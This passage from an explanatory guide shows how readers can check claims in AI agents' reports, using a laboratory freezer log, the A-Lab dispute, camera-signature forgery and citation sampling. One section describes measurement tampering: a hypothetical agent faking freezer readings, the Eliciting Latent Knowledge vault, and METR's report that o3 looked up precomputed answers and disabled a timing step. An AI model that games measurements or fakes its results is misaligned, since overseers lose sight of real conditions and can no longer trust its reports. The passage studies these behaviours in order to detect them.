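The last step helps to confirm that the readings come from this freezer, not another one or an old file. If the samples are too valuable to risk opening the door, the manager can take the probe out for a minute instead. Either test shows that the probe responds, but not that its readings are accurate.

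Suppose the manager finds these readings, in °C:

| Time | Main probe | Second probe |
|---|---|---|
| 01:50 | −80.4 | −79.1 |
| 02:00 | −79.7 | −78.5 |
| 02:10 | −80.0 | −79.0 |
| 02:20 | −80.0 | −74.2 |
| 02:30 | −80.0 | −71.6 |
| 02:40 | −80.0 | −75.3 |
| 02:50 | −79.6 | −78.2 |

The steady difference of about one degree at the start is probably harmless, since the probes are on different shelves. But from 02:10 to 02:40 the main probe's value did not change, while the second probe warmed by more than seven degrees and cooled again. Most likely, the connection dropped and the server filled the gap with the last value it had received. The main probe's logger may still hold the missing readings.

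An agent with only the main probe's readings would have written statement (e) in good faith, but the statement would have been false. The manager's note could read: "The second probe read −71.6 °C at 02:30, with an uncertainty of ±0.5 °C. The main probe's readings from 02:20 to 02:40 are missing. The freezer may have been warmer between readings."

Two probes are less useful if one fault can stop both. If each fails independently on one night in a hundred, both fail on one night in ten thousand. If they also share a power supply that fails on one night in a thousand, they fail together about eleven times as often. A shared network or a faulty reference thermometer can cause the same problem. A thermocouple, which measures temperature by the voltage between two metals, pairs well with a platinum probe because it tends to fail in different ways.

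### The A-Lab dispute

Even when an instrument works properly, people and software can misinterpret its readings. The best-known example from an automated laboratory comes from A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. Its software chooses recipes for new materials, and its robots mix and heat the powders. An instrument then directs X-rays at the product. Crystals scatter X-rays strongly at certain angles, producing a pattern of peaks that depends on how the atoms are arranged.

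To identify the product, software calculates the diffraction pattern that a proposed crystal structure would give, then adjusts the structure until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. Chemists call this Rietveld refinement. In November 2023, the team published *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, which reported 41 novel compounds from 58 targets in 17 days.

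The chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop soon challenged this. They and their colleagues reanalysed the published patterns and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) found at least one of four problems in 35 of the 36 compounds that the A-Lab team had classed as full successes.

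| Problem | Compounds affected |
|---|---|
| The proposed structure fits the measured pattern very badly | 18 |
| The team fitted a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing shows that the atoms have the predicted order, and a known disordered version exists | 24 |
| The team identified the compound correctly, but it was already known | 3 |

The compound Mg₃NiO₄ illustrates the most common problem. In the predicted crystal, magnesium and nickel atoms each have their own places. Chemists have long known of mixtures of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide in which the two metals are distributed randomly over the same places. The ordered crystal should produce an extra peak at about 21.1 degrees, and A-Lab's pattern doesn't have one.

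The size of the crystal's repeating unit also fits a random mixture. It measured 4.203 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), about a quarter of the way from pure magnesium oxide (4.214) to pure nickel oxide (4.172), as expected for three magnesium atoms to each nickel atom. The robots had therefore combined the ingredients in the right proportions, and the instrument had measured the product well enough to show this, but the product was probably a familiar material.

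For some compounds, even a perfect fit to the X-ray pattern could not have shown whether the atoms were ordered or disordered. The ordered and disordered versions of one compound of tin, antimony and lead give almost identical patterns, because tin and antimony atoms scatter X-rays almost equally.

Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs, which reduced the quality of the data, and they do not present their own fits as definitive. Gerbrand Ceder, one of A-Lab's leaders, had already replied to Palgrave's first criticisms in December 2023. Chemistry World (2024) reports that Ceder provided more data in support of the compounds. He accepted that a human could do a better refinement, but said the team wanted to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve.

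Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues write in *Author Correction* (*Nature*, January 2026) that "novel" meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound that was in the training data by mistake, which left 40 reported successes among 57 targets. After refitting the patterns by hand, they confirmed 36 of the 40 and classed the other four as inconclusive. Peer reviewers assessed the new analysis.

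The paper is now titled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, without the word "novel", and reports a success rate of 63% instead of 71%. A copy in the PubMed Central archive gives the corrected figures in the text, but a short summary near the top still has the old ones, "41 novel compounds from a set of 58 targets", so an agent could quote either set of figures from the same page.

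The two analyses seem to contradict each other partly because they test different things. Szymanski and colleagues count a synthesis as successful if it produces the target or a partly disordered version of it. Leeman and colleagues ask whether the product differs from known materials, so they don't count a disordered version that is already known as new. The two sets of 36 compounds also differ. Leeman and colleagues' set includes two that needed human help and leaves out seven that made up less than half of their samples.

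The claim to have discovered new materials therefore no longer holds up, but the claim to have made most of the target compounds does, under the broader definition of success. The evidence that the compounds were made is still mainly X-ray patterns. Leeman and colleagues point out that many chemical societies also require a measurement of which elements a new material contains. This measurement could rule out some other explanations of a pattern, though it would not show whether the atoms are ordered.

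### Better evidence from automated laboratories

Members of the A-Lab team have since developed Dara, a program that gives more than one answer (Fei, McDermott and colleagues, 2025). It starts with the known crystal structures that the elements in a sample could form and picks those whose peaks fit the measured pattern. It refines each one, then tries adding a second structure, a third and so on. It stops when another structure no longer improves the fit enough, or when the combination has five structures.

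Dara then lists all the combinations that fit well, including those containing only known materials. A chemist can choose between them or use another instrument to decide. This would have been useful for Mg₃NiO₄, where the important comparison was between a new crystal and a familiar mixture. But Dara can compare only the structures in its reference set, so it can't list a compound missing from that set.

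A-Lab used Dara in a much larger study, *Predicting solid-state reaction onset temperatures from high-throughput pairwise synthesis* (2026), which started with 1,035 samples. The robots could not recover 26 of them as powder, and the researchers excluded nine more because the refinement was poor, leaving 1,000. A reader can see from these counts that the losses were small, but if an agent reported only "1,000 samples analysed", the reader could not tell whether it had left out 35 or 3,500.

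Xu and colleagues recommend counting attempted experiments, valid experiments and confirmed claims separately. In their comparison of 28 systems, they also distinguish repeating a test from confirming its result with a different kind of physical measurement. Repeating a test can catch a spilled powder or a loose cable, but will usually reproduce an error in the method. They do not accept a comparison with a computer benchmark as physical confirmation.

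They also warn against treating success at one task as evidence of success at another. NASA's Perseverance rover used automatic navigation for about 90% of a 32.1 km stretch on Mars. This is good evidence that the navigation works, but it provides no evidence about the rocks along the way.

### Cameras that sign their pictures

A camera is also a sensor, so the manager might accept a photograph of the freezer's display as evidence. Some cameras now sign their pictures under the C2PA standard by attaching Content Credentials that include a hash of the image data.

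Leica sold the first consumer camera with this feature in October 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). In May 2026, Canon (2026) announced a system that issues certificates to two of its camera models and adds trusted timestamps to their pictures. The system is for news organisations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

Nikon released the signing feature for its Z6III camera on 27 August 2025 (Nikon, 2025). According to Nikon's manual, the feature records the camera, the date and time, and the photographer. On 4 September, the company confirmed a flaw that the photographer Adam Horshack had found in the camera's multiple exposure mode, which combines several pictures into one. The flaw allowed a certified camera to sign a picture that came from an uncertified one.

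PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes how Horshack later used the same flaw to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. Horshack converted the picture to Nikon's file format and inserted it into a file from a second camera, which had no certificate. Horshack then used the multiple exposure mode on the certified camera, which produced an exact digital copy of the AI picture with a valid Nikon signature.

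Nikon suspended the service and revoked every certificate it had issued, as Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* also reports. Nikon told customers that the credentials on their existing pictures "cannot be used as proof of provenance", so photographers who had used the service honestly lost their proof too.

The revocation also had little effect on people who verified pictures with the usual tools, because those tools did not check for revoked certificates by default. Horshack's forgeries still passed until Horshack turned that check on. Cameras that already had a certificate could also keep signing pictures until their owners next connected them to Nikon's online service. Anyone who relies on a signed picture should find out whether the tool used to verify it checks for revocation.

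Even without a flaw like Nikon's, the signature covers less than many viewers assume. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) finds that the C2PA specifications promise only that a checker can detect changes to the credentials and to certain parts of the file. It argues that a sound system should protect the whole file and make sure that the camera and checker agree on the time.

*Signing Right Away* (2025) points out that an ordinary app signs whatever picture it receives and can't verify that the picture came from the camera's sensor. A camera with protected hardware can make it harder to substitute another picture. Neither the app nor the camera can establish that the scene was real, because even a secure camera will correctly sign a photograph of a screen, a staged event or a stopped clock.

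For statement (e), a signed photograph of the freezer's display would be fairly good evidence that a particular camera recorded a display reading −80 °C. The manager would still need to know which freezer it was and whether its probe was accurate. One photograph also shows the reading at only one moment of the night. A missing signature is not evidence of forgery, because screenshots and most uploads remove the credentials. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) therefore treats the origin of a picture without credentials as unresolved.

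### When an AI system can change the reading

Apart from Horshack's demonstration, the errors so far have been accidents. A different problem arises if training or instructions reward an AI system for good readings, because changing a reading may be easier than changing the condition it measures. Suppose the laboratory's agent must keep the temperature log at −80 °C, but the freezer weakens until it can only reach −72 °C. The agent could call a technician, but it could also add a correction of −8 °C in the logging software. The log would then return to −80 °C while the samples stayed too warm.

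*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, describes this problem with an imaginary vault. An AI system controls the vault and must protect a diamond, and people judge its success from a camera image. If the system learns to produce good camera images, it might keep the diamond safe, or it might let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The image looks the same in both cases. More sensors make the trick harder, but a sufficiently capable system might fool all of them. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* asks how to train such a system to report whether the diamond is there even if no sensor would reveal its absence.

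Researchers later called this measurement tampering and began to test ways of detecting it. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) provides four collections of text examples, each with several measurements of whether something happened. A detector has to separate real successes from tampering in cases where every measurement indicates success. The paper's methods beat simple alternatives on most of the collections but fell short of the best possible score. The researchers recommended building better benchmarks and training AI systems in settings where tampering could occur.

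In June 2025, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported that it had asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The model's code instead looked up the answer that the scoring software had already calculated. It also switched off the step that made the timer wait for the processor to finish, so the timer could no longer measure the speed correctly. The researchers could find this by reading the code, but not from a good score alone.

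In the freezer, the manager could detect the false correction by checking the raw resistance of the platinum wire, which is about 71.5 ohms at −72 °C but would be 68.3 ohms at −80 °C. The door test would not reveal it, because the reading would still rise when the manager opened the door. If someone had instead moved the probe next to the cooling element at the agent's request, the raw resistance would also look normal. The manager would need a second logger among the samples, with settings that the agent can't change.

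## Choosing and combining evidence for a whole report

Few users have time to hash every file, open every citation and call every recipient. The choice of checks depends first on the type of claim, because a hash can't show that an email arrived or that a freezer was cold.

| Type of claim | Suitable evidence | Cheapest adequate check | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A source says X | An exact quotation | Search for the words in your own copy and read the text around them | Whether the source is right |
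| This version applied | Dated snapshots and the date the version took effect | Compare the snapshots on either side of the day | Brief changes between snapshots |
| This file was used | The publisher's hash and the agent's code | Hash the agent's copy and rerun the code | What the agent ran the first time |
| This existed first | An external timestamp and the time the data became available | Verify the timestamp and ask the publisher for the release time | Hidden attempts and advance copies |
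| This action was taken | A record that the recipient holds | Ask the recipient | Other actions that nobody reported |
| The world is now so | Raw readings from an instrument | Compare them with a second instrument | What happened between readings |

The first check includes reading because a genuine quotation often supports only part of a claim, as Zhang and colleagues found with medical answers. All six checks are meant for a user who doubts the agent but trusts the publisher, the recipient and the owner of the instrument.

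A rough calculation can help decide whether a check is worth the time. Suppose 10% of similar claims are false, the check catches 95% of those, and acting on a false one would waste two hours. On average, the check saves 0.10 × 0.95 × 120 minutes, or about 11 minutes. That justifies a two-minute phone call but not a half-hour search, unless an error could ruin samples that took years to collect.

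### The laboratory report from start to finish

Suppose the agent delivers its report on the morning of 3 March 2026. The laboratory manager splits the report's five statements into ten claims and ranks the statements by the harm an error would do, giving more weight to irreversible harm. The freezer comes first because spoiled samples are lost for good. The storage limit is next because staff will rely on it for months. The email ranks low because someone can resend it if it went astray.

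| Rank | Claim | Harm if it is wrong | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (e) The freezer stayed at −80 °C all night | Samples spoil | Raw readings from the second probe | Fail: −71.6 °C at 02:30 |
| 2 | (a) The guideline contains the quoted words | Staff use the wrong limit | Text search in the publisher's copy | Pass |
| 2 | (a) That version was in force on 3 March | The same | Snapshots and effective date | Fail: it took effect on 1 April |
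| 3 | (b) The agent's file is the published one | The figures describe other data | Publisher's hash | Pass |
| 3 | (b) It has 12,480 rows | Data are missing | Row count | Pass |
| 3 | (b) The agent analysed it | The figures have another origin | Rerun of the code, search for a receipt | Cannot tell |
| 4 | (d) Three people received the summary (three claims) | Someone misses it | Three phone calls | Pass, pass, fail: one address was misspelt |
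| 5 | (c) The plan came before the data | The result deserves less weight | Timestamp and publisher's release time | Pass |

"Pass" means that the evidence establishes the claim as the agent wrote it, and "fail" means that the evidence contradicts it. Everything else is "cannot tell". For example, the agent's code might produce the right figures when the manager runs it, but nobody kept a receipt from the original run. The manager may believe that the agent ran the code, but should still record "cannot tell", because a later reader can't distinguish a "pass" based on belief from one based on evidence.

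The manager looks at the freezer at once but can't finish checking statement (a) until an archive has a snapshot from after 3 March, which happens on 9 March. Six of the ten claims pass, three fail and one remains open. Only statement (c) survives as the agent wrote it. The manager then rewrites the report:

> - Version 4 of the storage guideline was in force on 3 March 2026, with a limit of −60 °C. From 1 April, version 5 requires laboratories to keep plasma at or below −70 °C, or at −20 °C if they will analyse it within 30 days.
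> - The agent's copy of readings.csv is identical to the published file and has 12,480 rows. Running the agent's code on this copy produces the reported figures. We have no record of the original run.
> - The analysis plan existed by 09:14 UTC on 2 March. The publisher released the data at 10:30 UTC and reports that nobody had an advance copy.
> - Two of the three recipients have the summary. The third address was misspelt.
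> - The warmest reading overnight was −71.6 °C (±0.5 °C), at 02:30. The main probe's readings from 02:20 to 02:40 are missing, and the freezer may have been warmer between readings. We don't yet know the cause.

The new version is longer and less impressive, but staff can act on it. They need to call a technician, correct an address and prepare for a stricter limit in April. If the emailed summary repeated statement (a) or (e), the two people who received it also need a correction.

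### Forty citations and too little time

Suppose the agent also writes a background review with 40 citations, and in four of them the source doesn't exist or doesn't support the claim. The manager checks ten citations at random.

The sample misses all four bad citations only if they are all among the 30 that the manager leaves unchecked. The chance that one particular bad citation is unchecked is 30/40. If it is, 29 of the other 39 citations are unchecked too, so the chance for the next bad one is 29/39, and so on. With 20 checked, the calculation starts from 20/40:

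10 checked: 30/40 × 29/39 × 28/38 × 27/37 = 0.300

20 checked: 20/40 × 19/39 × 18/38 × 17/37 = 0.053

Checking ten therefore misses all four about 30% of the time, and checking 20 misses them about 5% of the time. The same method gives the chance of missing every bad citation in other cases:

| Bad citations among 40 | 10 checked | 20 checked | 30 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 50% | 25% |
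| 2 | 56% | 24% | 6% |
| 4 | 30% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 8 | 8% | 0.2% | Almost 0 |

Sampling is a good way to tell whether a review is generally careless, but it is likely to miss a single error. A clean sample of ten is weak evidence, because even if nine of the 40 citations were bad, about 5% of such samples would be clean. If the sample contains a bad citation, the manager should check the rest or send the review back.

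The manager has to choose the sample with random numbers, because an agent asked to pick ten examples may pick its best ones. Grouping the citations by source first also helps. If twelve of them refer to the same outdated guideline, the manager can find the problem in all twelve by opening it once.

Random sampling is the wrong method for checking claims that the conclusion depends on. To find these claims, the manager can cross out each one in turn and see whether the conclusion still follows. Suppose it depends on three of the 40 citations. A random sample of 20 includes all three only 12% of the time (20/40 × 19/39 × 18/38). If the four bad citations are scattered at random, there is a 28% chance that at least one of the three is bad (1 − 36/40 × 35/39 × 34/38). The manager should check all three in full, including whether the version is right and whether the source supports the claim,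 and sample only from the other 37.

Experienced readers already prioritize this way. The twelve peer reviewers interviewed for *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) checked citations selectively and generally considered them less important than other parts of a paper.

A program can look up all 40 references, but a person still has to review every reference it flags. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested such programs on 2,526 references with 14 types of invented detail and found that the programs can miss invented details and flag correct references. Suppose a program flags 90% of bad references and 10% of good ones. If four of the 40 references are bad, it will flag about seven, and about half of those flags will be false alarms.

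In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), automatic lookup alone agreed with human labels on only 46% of a hand-checked sample. The lookup couldn't distinguish an invented work from one missing from its databases, or judge whether a real work supported the claim. The researchers therefore gave all 31,980 citations that the lookup failed to confirm to an AI model with web search.

### When several items amount to one

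A second piece of evidence may not make a claim safer if it can fail for the same reason as the first. Suppose 10% of unchecked claims are false, and each of two checks passes 5% of false claims and all true ones.

Out of 10,000 claims, 9,000 are true and 1,000 are false. The first check passes all the true claims and 50 of the false ones. If the second check fails independently, it passes 5% of those 50, or 2.5 on average. The chance that a claim is false after passing both checks is

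2.5 / (9,000 + 2.5) = 0.03%

Now suppose both checks read the same log, so whatever deceives one also deceives the other. The second check then passes all 50 false claims:

50 / (9,000 + 50) = 0.55%

This is the same as the risk after one check, so the second check has added nothing. A partly shared cause of failure also raises the risk. If a faulty recorder makes both checks pass 1% of false claims, and the checks otherwise fail independently, the remaining risk is about 0.13%. That is more than four times the risk if the checks were fully independent, although each check still passes only 5% of false claims.

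A weak check from another source can therefore reduce the risk more than a strong one from the same source. Suppose the manager follows the log check with a phone call that would miss 30% of errors, independently of the log. Of the 50 false claims that passed the log check, 15 remain, and the risk falls to 0.17%.

The laboratory's evidence has several shared causes:

| Statement | Items that seem separate | Shared cause | What would add to them |
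|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | The agent's quotation and its saved copy of the page | One download by the agent | The manager's own copy |
| (b) | The file and the hash next to it | The publisher's web server | A hash printed in the article about the data |
| (c) | Two timestamps on the plan | The publisher's word for when the data came out | A record of the agent's first download |
| (d) | A status line, a log entry and a signed receipt | The agent's software | A call to the recipient |
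| (e) | The server's log, a graph and the agent's average | The main probe's connection | A second probe with its own battery |

For statement (c), the two timestamps are independent evidence of the plan's date, but not of when the agent first saw the data.

Different checks can also catch the same errors. Liu switched off individual checks in the program that decides whether an agent may stop. Without the check for failed tool calls, the program still approved none of the 36 runs with a hidden error message, because other checks stopped them. But when the program no longer recalculated answers, it approved all 36 runs with an altered value. Switching off checks in this way shows which ones a laboratory needs most, at least for the faults tested.

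### Whether readers open the sources

Evidence can reveal an error only if someone opens it. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed the web browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. People clicked on a cited source in about 1% of their visits to result pages with an AI summary, although, according to Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), 88% of the summaries cited at least three sources.

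The researchers collected the summaries by repeating the searches in April, so some may have differed from the ones people saw. They also counted clicks on only the first three sources. Most everyday searches probably don't need checking, so the 1% figure may not apply to important questions.

Surveys give much higher figures. In Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), 33% of people who had seen AI search answers said they always or often click the links. This survey covered several countries and counted people instead of visits, but if a third of people really clicked often, the share of visits with a click should be far above 1%. *GhostCite* (2026), a study of invalid citations, suggests that researchers may also overstate their checking, because 86.7% reported verifying references while 41.5% admitted risky practices.

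*Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (Reuters Institute, 2026) reports that 4% of respondents always or often click through from chatbots to news sources. This figure is also easy to misread, because it includes people who don't use chatbots for news. Only 9% of respondents do, and 42% of them always or often click through, according to the journalism network GIJN. These users are more likely than users of search engines or social media to give verification as a reason for clicking.

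People do little checking even when asked to judge accuracy. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, had twelve students evaluate answers from nine AI systems. The students engaged most with ChatGPT's references, but even those had a hover rate of only about 22% and a click rate of about 12%. Average satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5. With so few participants, the result is preliminary, but it agrees with the browsing data.

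*Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (Haddad, Bareket and colleagues, 2026) studied logs of more than 200,000 queries from two research tools. It found that users engaged more with the supporting citations as they gained experience.

### How citations and labels affect trust

Citations make people trust an answer more, even if the citations are irrelevant. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions and rated their trust in the answers. Some answers had no citations, and others had one or five, which were either relevant or taken at random from other people's questions. Participants trusted answers with citations more, but five citations raised trust no more than one did.

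Random citations raised trust, but less than relevant ones did. Participants checked the citations of only 193 of 1,976 answers, and checking meant only moving the mouse over a citation to see its address. When they checked random citations, they trusted the answer no more than an answer without citations. Seeing the address apparently removed the undeserved trust, but people who already doubted an answer may also have been more likely to look.

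Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a larger experiment with 4,927 US adults. Links raised trust as much when they were broken or invented as when they were valid. The two studies differ on whether link quality matters, perhaps because a link from someone else's question looks wrong at a glance, while an invented link can look relevant.

Offering a check can have a similar effect. In *UXer-AI Collaboration Process for Enhancing Trust* (2025), designers tried an AI tool with buttons for seeing the source, double-checking and comparing answers. Participants said that having these functions increased their trust, and one felt this way even when the double-check returned no result.

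Some "verified" labels do reflect actual checking. *Verified, not generated* (Dang and Nguyen, 2026) describes an economics course in which a teaching assistant compared every AI-generated podcast, question list and study guide with the course documents before students received them, labelled "AI-generated and academically verified". According to interviews and feedback from 36 students, the label gave them a reason to use the material, and they continued to question it. The study had no group that received the same material without the label, so it can't separate the label's effect from that of the material.

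A label can also remain on a document after someone has changed the text, so it should identify the version that the checker read.

### What routine evidence costs

The most obvious drawback is the time required. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to judge AI answers about short science articles. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third group had an AI model's explanation of the answer.

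| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted as right | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers accepted (calculated) | About 26% | About 19% | About 60% |

The last row is calculated from the two above it. With the AI explanation, people accepted 86.5% of answers when only 70% were right, so wrong acceptances exceeded wrong rejections by 16.5 percentage points. Together, the two kinds of mistake made up 19.2% of judgements. Wrong acceptances were therefore (16.5 + 19.2) / 2, or about 17.9% of judgements. Since 30% of the answers were wrong, people accepted about 60% of the wrong answers.

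The explanation saved 20 seconds per answer but more than doubled the share of errors that got through. This doesn't show in the overall accuracy, because people with the explanation rarely rejected a right answer. The model was small, and the researchers had asked it to justify each answer, so a stronger model with neutral instructions might do less harm. The three paragraphs were the best compromise for simple facts. The full article may be safer for lists and summaries, which draw on more of the text.

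At these speeds, checking 40 answers would take about half an hour with full articles and 22 minutes with selected paragraphs. Academic papers would take longer. An agent saves its reader much of this time by attaching the relevant passage to each claim, but attaching an argument for its own answer may do harm.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review by Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), reaches a similar conclusion. In the studies it compares, people relied less on wrong answers when they had sources, but explanations could make them rely more on both right and wrong answers. General warnings that AI makes mistakes had weak and mixed effects, while information about where a system tends to fail seemed more promising. A note such as "the agent often confuses publication dates with effective dates" is therefore likely to help more than "please check important information".

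Keeping evidence can also expose private information. A full record of the laboratory's emails contains names, addresses and perhaps patients' details, and a saved web page may show the account of whoever was logged in. Before releasing their logs, Haddad and colleagues removed the queries in which an AI model had detected personal information, less than 1% of the total. A laboratory can restrict access to its records, set a deletion date and give outsiders only the parts they need. It should never ask a public archive to save a page with private content.

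Supplying evidence can also create false assurance, which is a harder problem to see. If every report comes with a folder of hashes and receipts, readers may stop opening the folder, and then they won't notice a made-up hash. Someone should regularly recheck a few randomly chosen items, including some from reports that look fine.

Saving evidence usually takes far less work than checking it, and people may not realize they need the evidence until after an error. A sensible routine is to save evidence for every important task, check the claims that the conclusion depends on, and check a sample of the rest. For a restaurant recommendation or a first draft, even saving evidence may not be worth the effort.

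### What to request before the work starts

Much of this evidence exists only for a short time. Nobody can timestamp a plan retroactively, and a temperature logger may overwrite its oldest readings. Some products never reveal the evidence. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) found that five research agents cited mostly from search results instead of pages they had opened. The study couldn't measure this for Gemini Deep Research because that service returns only the final report and its links.

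A user can give an agent the following request before it begins:

As you work, you should save your evidence in a separate folder. It should contain a copy of every source you cite, with its address, version and retrieval time, and you should mark any source you saw only in search results. For each claim from a source, you should save the exact words that support all of it. The folder should also contain the original data files, unchanged, with their SHA-256 hashes, and your analysis plan, with an external timestamp from before you open the data. You should add the code you run, its output and any random seeds, as well as the full result of every tool call, including errors, and the message number of every email. If you average sensor readings, you should save the raw readings and their times as well as the averages. You should also list what you skipped, failed to do or tried more than once.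 The folder should not contain passwords or any personal data that a checker won't need. For each claim, you should write what you checked and how, instead of "verified".

The agent could still invent the contents of the folder, so the operator should also turn on logging that the agent can't alter. Trying the request on a small task first helps, because it will show within minutes whether the product can save tool results and retrieval times.
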